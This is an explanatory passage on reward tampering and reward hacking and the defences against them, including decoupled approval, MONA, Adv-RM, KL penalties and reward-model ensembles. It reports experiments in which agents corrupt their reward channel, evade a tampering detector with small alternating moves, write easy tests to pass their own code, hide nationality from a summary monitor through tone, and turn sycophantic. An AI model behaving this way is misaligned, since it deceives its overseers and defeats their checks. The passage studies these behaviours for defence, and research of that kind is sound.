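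Another objection is that tampering is too poorly defined a concept to build a detector around. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) concede that it can be hard to define precisely even when particular cases seem clear, and that they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that interferes with a measurement from one that merely fails to keep it working. In practice, they compare an agent's rate of false readings with that of a baseline agent. The benchmark avoids much of the difficulty because its labels record whether the outcome occurred, such as whether the diamond is in the list, and not whether anyone tampered. This helps less when the outcome itself is vague, as with user satisfaction.

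Mechanistic anomaly detection extends the idea behind the dirtiness probe. It examines how a model reaches a prediction on trusted cases and flags a new case if the model reaches the same prediction by a different internal route. The SmartVault's predictor normally predicts footage of a diamond because the diamond will be on its stand, so a detector should flag a case where it predicts the same footage because of a loop. Such a detector wouldn't need to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones, but it would have to ignore harmless novelty, since a legitimate new way of stopping a robber may also lead to the prediction by an unfamiliar route.

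### Ratings for actions not taken

A detector that works on existing data may fail once an agent trains against it. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, tested this in REALab, a simulated 3D world. In most simulations, the program sends the reward directly to the agent, but in REALab the distance between two blocks in the world encodes the reward. An agent can therefore change its own reward by pushing a block. Moving one of the blocks corrupts a single reading, and moving the other corrupts every later one.

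The agent had to collect small apples worth 1 point each, then unlock a door and take a large apple worth 10, which ended the episode. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent ignored the apples and carried the blocks around. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to detect this behaviour, and it detected every tampering episode by an agent that wasn't in its training data. But when they penalised a new agent using the detector's output, the agent learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes. They note that developers could instead use a detector only to decide whether to release a system, which gives the agent no training signal for evading it.

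Their own method, decoupled approval, needs no detector. At each step the agent picks two actions independently, using the same rule. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other. Training uses only this rating, which should already account for the action's long-term consequences.

The method works if tampering changes all ratings by the same amount. If the supervisor's true rating of the queried action k is δ(k), and the action actually taken adds c to the reported rating, the agent receives δ(k) + c. Because the agent chose the queried action and the taken action independently, c is on average the same for every k, so it cancels when training compares one k with another.

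Suppose gathering apples deserves a rating of 1, tampering deserves 0, tampering adds 10 to any rating the agent receives, and the agent does each half the time. Under ordinary training, the agent sees 1 when it gathers and 10 when it tampers, so it learns to tamper. Under decoupled approval, gathering averages 1 + 5 = 6 and tampering averages 0 + 5 = 5. Both averages are 5 too high, but gathering still leads by the correct margin of 1. The supervisor only has to see that tampering does nothing useful, and doesn't have to recognise it as tampering.

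The assumption fails when an action raises only its own rating. If tampering adds 10 only to ratings of tampering, its average rating is 10 times the probability that the agent tampers. At 50% that gives 5, well above the 1 for gathering. Below 10% gathering stays ahead, which fits the researchers' suggestion that the method might still work while such actions are rare. They may not be rare with human supervisors. An assistant that puts its user in a good mood might raise every rating equally, but one that gets the user hooked on a game raises the rating for offering more games.

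| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

Q-learning estimates a value for each action, while policy gradients adjust the probability of each action directly. The agent with a secure reward channel had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate probably reflects accidental collisions. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate, but most of the improvement came before decoupling. The plain approval agents, which received ratings of the actions they took, tampered in 18% or 26% of episodes.

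Those agents looked only one step ahead, because the supervisor's rating already covered the later consequences. They had no reason to go to the blocks, but moved them when the search for apples brought the agents close. Kumar and colleagues describe the same opportunism. The added benefit of decoupling will therefore depend on how close the agent's normal route comes to a chance to tamper.

The ratings in this experiment came from a network that Uesato and colleagues had trained with secure access to the true reward, so they were about as good as ratings could be. A human supervisor would have to judge actions that the agent never takes, without seeing their results, and would have to do so often. The agents in the experiment took around 100 million steps.

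### Short-sighted agents and far-sighted ratings

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, rely on the short-sightedness itself. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action if the total of all later rewards is high. MONA strengthens it according to

immediate reward + approval

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. An agent can still carry out a long plan, but only if the individual steps look sensible to the overseer, and a step that merely prepares a later deception earns nothing from the deception's success.

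One of their tests, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a small grid with two boxes and a hole, and the agent should push one box into the hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. If it blocks the camera's view with one box, it can push both into the hole before the episode ends and score twice.

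Suppose the intended route takes 10 steps and earns 1 − 0.10 = 0.90, while the route that blocks the camera takes 30 steps and earns 2 − 0.30 = 1.70. An agent that adds up all its future rewards blocks the camera. Now suppose the approval for a step is the score still available to an agent that behaves as intended. After one step along the intended route, 9 steps remain and the approval is 0.91. If a step towards the camera puts the box one step further from the hole, 11 steps remain and the approval is 0.89. The short-sighted agent therefore takes the step along the intended route, and the extra 0.80 it could earn by blocking the camera does not affect its choice.

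The experiment had the same result. An agent that looked one step ahead left the camera alone, and agents with a longer horizon learned to block it. Farquhar and colleagues then added noise to the approval to imitate an overseer with poorer foresight. The agent then needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, it performed well at some horizons without blocking the camera. The grid is a convenient test case because the experimenters derived the approval from a policy that already behaved as intended, and they knew the distance to the camera. Someone choosing a horizon for a real task would have to guess how many steps a deception takes.

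Two further tests used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were correct but too easy, then poor programs that passed them. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the programs did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. Both methods used the same feedback, and both models tried this strategy during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

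In the other test, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the summaries still didn't mention nationality, and the monitor that checked them found almost nothing to penalise. But the model described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and its decisions followed the summary's tone. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality in an application didn't affect its decisions.

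This protection works only if the overseer's approval isn't based on outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task and used its result as the approval, the model began to encode nationality in its summaries again. Relying on cleverer forecasters can have the same effect. If traders in a prediction market noticed the coded tone, they would forecast a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why the forecast was high.

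MONA also can't prevent a deception that takes a single step. In the programming task, the model could still special-case its program for the test inputs. An agent can flatter a user in one reply, or mislead the overseer about the action it is proposing. The plain approval agents in REALab looked only one step ahead and still grabbed a block within reach. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

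Agents trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognise as good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo won a game against the champion Lee Sedol in which top players at first took its move 37 for a blunder. An agent trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning that move. Because of this limitation, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose failures they expected developers to detect and fix.

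### Facts and standards

These defences bring what training rewards closer to the informed verdict F(s), the score the evaluator would give with full knowledge, but they don't improve that verdict. In the first vault theft, the evaluator would still award the point for an undamaged vault even with a perfect reporter. In the second, the evaluator already knew about the theft and still gave a 10, so the reporter adds no information.

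Decoupled approval and MONA train agents to meet the supervisor's standard. The proof for decoupled approval shows that, under its assumptions, training converges on the actions the supervisor rates highest, but it assumes that those ratings are accurate. A supervisor who counts glass replicas as diamonds will rate a plan to install a replica as highly as a plan to guard the original. If the replica is easier to obtain, even an agent with no reason to tamper with the camera will buy the glass, put it on the stand and truthfully report having done so.

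## Defences that correct the evaluator's verdicts

If a supervisor counts glass replicas as diamonds, better cameras don't help. A defence has to change how the supervisor judges what the cameras show, or limit how hard the AI system searches for things the supervisor overrates. Researchers have tried both mainly with reward models, because developers can retrain a reward model and decide how long a system trains against it.

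### Training a reward model against an attacker

Adversarial training needs a correct label for every attack. When the attack is a slightly altered picture, the original label still applies, but a newly written answer needs a new label. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proposes Adv-RM, which uses a second reward model to decide which answers are bad.

The attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning. Let R₁ be the score from the reward model under attack and R₂ the score from the second one, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let T be the average R₁ score of ordinary answers to the same prompt, meaning answers from the language model before RLHF. For an answer y, the attacker earns

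R₁(y) − λR₂(y), if R₁(y) > T

R₁(y) minus a large penalty, otherwise

The attacker therefore has to write answers that the first reward model scores above average and the second scores very low. The weight λ is greater than 1 so that a low score from the second model counts for more than a high score from the first. Suppose one answer scores 1 on the first model and −3 on the second, and another scores 5 and 1. With λ = 1, the attacker's reward is 4 for either answer, even though both models score the second answer above average. With λ = 10, the reward is 31 for the first answer and −5 for the second.

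An answer is classed as adversarial, without human review, if R₁ is above T and R₁ − λR₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary answers. Bukharin and colleagues tested whether disagreement between R₁ and R₂ indicates poor quality, using a larger "gold" reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. Disagreement had almost no correlation with the gold score among ordinary answers (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among the attacker's answers, so extreme disagreement was a fairly good sign of a bad answer.

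Each adversarial answer then becomes the worse half of a new comparison. The better half is an ordinary answer to the same prompt, one that R₁ scored above average. The researchers added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original human comparisons, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked it too. Adding more than that made the final language model worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar to each other.

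Before this training, human judges counted 79% to 100% of the attacks as successful, depending on the reward model. An attack succeeds if the reward model scores the attacker's answer higher than another answer that the judge prefers.

| Reward model under attack | Success, human judges | Success, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Success, Llama 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
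| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The human figures come from four annotators and only 50 answer pairs per method. The 24% may be too low because, as Bukharin and colleagues point out, the same answers can fool both the reward model and an AI judge.

The attacker found a different weakness in each reward model. One gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Each reward model received the full text, so it either misread the answers or misjudged their value. It is hard to tell which, as with the judges that approved empty answers.

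Bukharin and colleagues report that the attack no longer worked after two rounds of retraining the reward models. Language models trained with the retrained reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as under ordinary RLHF. Their best performance was only slightly higher, so the main benefit is that training goes wrong later. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

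### Attacks the training didn't cover

Adv-RM's final test used the same kind of attack that had supplied the training data. Tests like this have misled researchers before. The talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* describes a supposedly attack-resistant defence for image classifiers, published at a top security conference. After a one-character change to the attack code, the classifier's accuracy under attack was 5%, compared with 92% on clean images.

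Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested whether protection against one attack on a reward model carries over to others. They didn't test Adv-RM. Their attacks edited a rejected answer, for up to 512 steps, until it outscored the answer people had chosen. Training the reward model on a mixture of attacks reduced the attack success rate from 93% to 63% for simple typing errors and word changes, and from 95% to 65% for word swaps guided by the reward model's internals. A third attack, which wasn't in the training mixture, used another language model to suggest plausible replacement words. It still succeeded 97% of the time, down from 99%, though it needed 83 edits on average instead of 49.

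Partial protection still helped in RLHF. An AI judge preferred the language model trained against the more robust reward model in about 46% of comparisons and the one trained against the ordinary reward model in 40% to 43%, and the rest were ties. The first model also drifted less from its starting point. These results support adversarial training in general, but the improvement is modest.

Adv-RM itself appears as a baseline in the work of Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed (sycophancy), and how often it gamed programming tests, for instance by hard-coding outputs. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B:

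| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Gaming of code tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% |
| RLHF with a penalty for drift | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on their own attacks | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% |
| Their auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% |

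Adv-RM clearly helps, but it leaves much of the increase in sycophancy and gaming in place. Beigi and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on disagreement between reward models. Gibberish may score highly on one reward model and not another, but two reward models trained on similar human preferences are likely to overrate the same flattering answer. When they do, Adv-RM never flags that answer as an attack. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation themselves.

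The auditor in the last row is a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal activity and estimates the probability A that a high-scoring answer is genuine. Training then uses the reward multiplied by A^γ. The auditor's estimates averaged 0.89 for 500 genuine answers and 0.21 for 500 exploits, although the reward model had scored the two groups almost equally, at 0.91 and 0.89. With γ = 2, an answer with A = 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward and one with A = 0.21 keeps about 4%. The reward model's internal activity therefore contained information that distinguished the two groups but was not reflected in its scores, much as image classifiers still contained evidence that they did not use.

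The auditor's designers made this comparison themselves, and they checked the auditor's examples of genuine answers against known correct results, which many tasks lack. They add that it may miss problems that originate in the human preferences. *HARVE* (2026) also suggests that reward models remain easy to exploit. It tested eight of them on 13 kinds of reward hacking and found severe failures on some kinds.

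### Ability and incentive

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, an essay from the research nonprofit FAR AI, Gleave (2023) expects weaknesses of this kind to persist. Many plans for making AI safe use a helper, such as a reward model or an auditing tool, to train or check a main system. Gleave distinguishes the main system's ability to exploit the helper from its incentive to do so.

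The main system's ability to exploit the helper depends on the computing power available for finding an exploit and on what the main system knows about the helper. It may know only roughly how the helper works, be able to query it, or have its full code. The main system doesn't have to be more sophisticated than the helper. For example, Gleave and others trained an opponent for the Go program KataGo using less than 14% of the computation that went into KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that plays better than any human.

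A system's incentive to exploit the helper depends on how developers use the helper. If the helper's output is the training signal, exploiting it is part of what training rewards. The incentive is much weaker if the helper only inspects the finished system. Some of it returns if developers adjust the training and try again after a failed inspection, because repeated attempts amount to a slow search for a system that passes.

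| Use of the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model for reinforcement learning | Medium | High | High |
| AI-assisted human oversight, such as debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Repeatedly amplifying an imitator with copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tool | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

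These ratings are Gleave's subjective judgements, but they help explain why adversarial training is difficult. It makes the reward model harder to exploit without reducing the system's incentive to exploit it. Imitation lowers that incentive, since the system gains nothing from an answer no human would give, but the system's performance then levels off at around the human level.

### Fresh labels during training

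One objection to the essay is that RLHF doesn't need a robust reward model if people keep supplying labels. When the language model finds an answer that the reward model overrates, it starts to give that answer often, so the answer turns up in the samples that developers send to human raters. The raters mark it down, the developers update the reward model, and the answer no longer earns a high reward. The language model may find another exploit, but the same process corrects that too.

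On this view, the reward model only has to be roughly right about the answers the language model currently gives, for long enough to improve the language model a little before the next update. The only consequence of weak robustness is then that more labels are needed. People who hold this view add that larger models seem to learn more from each label, and that companies have commercial reasons to fix a reward model's obvious mistakes early because they make products worse.

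However, the number of extra labels could be enormous. Suppose an exploit can combine any of 20 stylistic quirks. A reward model that learns to discount each quirk separately needs about 20 corrections, but one that learns only about the exact combination in each label needs 2²⁰, or about a million. At one minute per label, the first would take 20 minutes and the second about two years of nonstop work. Explicit adversarial training hasn't made models fully robust, and it isn't obvious why the adversarial training that happens incidentally in RLHF would do better.

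Gleave also worries that a system may exploit the reward model faster than people can respond. One remedy is to return the main system to an earlier checkpoint after each correction and retrain it with the updated reward model. The reward model then only has to avoid rewarding the same exploit again, but much of the training has to be repeated. Without the reset, the system keeps whatever it learned while the exploit was being rewarded. Later corrections might remove that behaviour, or they might teach the system to hide it better.

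Some evidence suggests that frequent updates help. The Atari reward models worked much better with new comparisons than when frozen. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) updated a language model's reward model after every batch of 64 prompts. The language model sampled sixteen answers to each prompt, and the update used a choice between two of them. Versions without a reward model improved less, so dropping it didn't solve the problem. Earlier methods with regular updates collapsed after some number of batches, and the researchers had to change the training rule to prevent this. Their labels came from a program that simulates human choices, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when an answer fools a person.

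The relabelling argument depends on people not being fooled. Its supporters acknowledge this, but they treat the robustness of people as a separate problem from the robustness of reward models. Gleave sets the same condition, calling correction relatively easy "so long as humans are not fooled by the exploit". This condition is crucial to the distinction between fooled observations and misjudged outcomes, because labels can correct only errors that the raters don't share.

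### When corrections teach the error

Suppose raters choose between an honest report of failure and a false report of success. A share q of them see through the false report and choose the honest one, while the rest choose the false one. In the usual statistical model of preferences, the reward model learns to score the false report higher by

ln((1 − q)/q)

If 20% of raters detect the falsehood, the false report gets an advantage of about 1.4 points. Collecting ten times as many labels would only make the estimate of that advantage more precise. The correction starts to work once more than half of the raters detect the falsehood. In the question-answering experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators approved 65% of the wrong answers after training with the task-specific reward. If those evaluators had provided new labels, they would have approved most of the errors that the labels were supposed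 to correct.

Fooled raters can damage a reward model that was right. Suppose the vault's reward model receives both the camera footage and the camera's log. The log records that an old file is playing, so the reward model gives the scene a 3. Raters who see just the footage give it a 10, and the developers treat the 3 as a mistake and retrain the model. It now gives a 10 to scenes whose log shows a replayed file. If such log entries appear mainly in scenes that the raters liked, the model may learn to reward the entries themselves.

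The raters gave a 10 because they were missing a fact, and they would withdraw that score if they learned it. The retrained reward model has the fact in its input and still outputs a 10. The raters' fooled observation now behaves like a wrong valuation in the reward model. Giving the raters a better view afterwards doesn't correct this until they also relabel those scenes.

Adv-RM's automatic labels carry a similar risk. If R₂ wrongly gives a low score to an unusual but excellent answer, the method may label that answer worse than an ordinary one, and the next reward model will learn to score it too low.

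### Limiting the search

Developers can also leave the reward model's errors in place and make the system less likely to choose outputs that the model misjudges. This can help because a reward model is useful only up to a point. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which training against an imperfect reward model eventually lowered the system's score from a stronger one.

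The usual precaution is a KL penalty, which charges the language model for drifting away from the model it started as. Training maximises

average reward − β · KL

where KL is the average of ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) over the answers y that the trained model gives. Here p(y) is the probability of an answer now and p₀(y) its probability at the start. The best possible policy under this rule gives each answer a probability proportional to p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β). This is the formula for sampling histories by their score, with β as the temperature, except that it also favours what the starting model would have done.

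Suppose the starting model gives an excellent answer 10% of the time, an exploit once in a million times, and an ordinary answer otherwise. The reward model scores excellent answers 2, exploits 10 and ordinary answers 0.

| β | Excellent answer | Exploit | Ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 0.01% | 77% |
| 1 | 44% | 1.3% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 99% | 0.2% |

A strong KL penalty almost eliminates the exploit but also suppresses the excellent answer. Weakening the penalty helps at first, but weakening it further leads to a collapse. The reward model makes the same mistake in every row. Beigi and colleagues found that the KL penalty cut sycophancy from 67.6% to 53.8% but lowered helpfulness by 9.1 points.

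The penalty protects against the exploit because the starting model rarely produces it. If the starting model produced it 10% of the time, as it might with flattery, about 93% of the answers would still be the exploit even at β = 2. The penalty also discourages strange but brilliant ideas just as it does strange exploits, since both start out improbable.

Another limit comes from drawing N answers from the starting model and keeping the highest-scoring one. This makes any answer at most N times as likely as before, so with N = 100, a one-in-a-million exploit has at most a 1-in-10,000 chance of appearing. According to Gleave, choosing the best of N can perform about as well as reinforcement learning with less drift, but a large N takes too much computation. A quantilizer is a related design that picks at random from the top answers, such as the top 1%. That sets the same hundredfold limit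 but loses some quality because it doesn't always pick the best answer.

Uncertainty penalties lower the scores of answers that the evaluator is likely to misjudge. Developers train several reward models and take the average of their scores minus a multiple of the standard deviation, or use the lowest score. If three models give gibberish 9, 1 and 2, the average is 4 and the standard deviation about 3.6, so subtracting one standard deviation leaves 0.4. An ordinary answer with scores of 5, 5 and 4 ends up with 4.2. But a flattering falsehood with scores of 9, 9 and 8 still gets 8.2, because the models agree.

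*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that earlier work found less reward hacking with such ensembles, but that developers have to train and run every model in them. The penalty also discourages good answers that are unfamiliar. For ordinary answers, it may add little except noise, since Bukharin and colleagues found almost no correlation between disagreement and quality.

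### What each defence leaves

The table covers defences that correct the evaluator's verdicts and those that correct what it knows. Defences that act on incentives or search leave the evaluator's errors in place but make the system less likely to benefit from them.

| Defence | Error it reduces | Assumption | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure and better sensors | Tampering, missing evidence | The agent can't interfere with them, and they cover what matters | Misread evidence, wrong valuation |
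| Honest reporter | Tampering, missing or misread evidence | Training produces the direct translator | Wrong valuation |
| Tampering detector | Tampering | Fakes leave different internal traces from real successes | Fakes without such traces, wrong valuation |
| Decoupled approval | Incentive to tamper | Tampering changes all ratings equally | The supervisor's own errors |
| MONA | Incentive for deception over several steps | The overseer approves steps without relying on their results | Deception in one step, wrong valuation |
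| Adv-RM | The reward model's misreadings and wrong valuations | A second reward model doesn't share them | Shared errors, tampering |
| Fresh human labels | Differences between reward model and raters | Raters aren't fooled, and labels arrive in time | The raters' errors of fact and value |
| Uncertainty penalty | Selection of answers that the models disagree about | The models make different mistakes | Shared errors |
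| KL penalty or best of N | Selection of rare, overrated answers | Bad answers are rare in the starting model | Common errors, and lost improvement |

Perfect sensors, with an evaluator who understands what they show, are not enough to correct every verdict. In the first vault theft, 4 of the 10 undeserved points came from tampering, 5 from missing or misread evidence and 1 from wrong valuation, so 1 point would remain. In the second theft, all 10 undeserved points came from wrong valuation, so all 10 would remain.

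Perfect values alone remove the 10 points in the second theft. In the first, subtracting the valuation error suggests that 9 points would remain, but the real result could be worse. The owner corrects the rule so that an undamaged but empty vault earns nothing. The evaluator, still watching the loop, sees a diamond on its stand and may again give a 10. If the live but badly angled feed would still have earned a 6, the split is now

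10 − 0 = 4 + 6 + 0

The point used to come from the evaluator valuing the outcome wrongly, and now comes from missing evidence. The evaluator's standard has improved, but the score will stay the same until someone also fixes the cameras.
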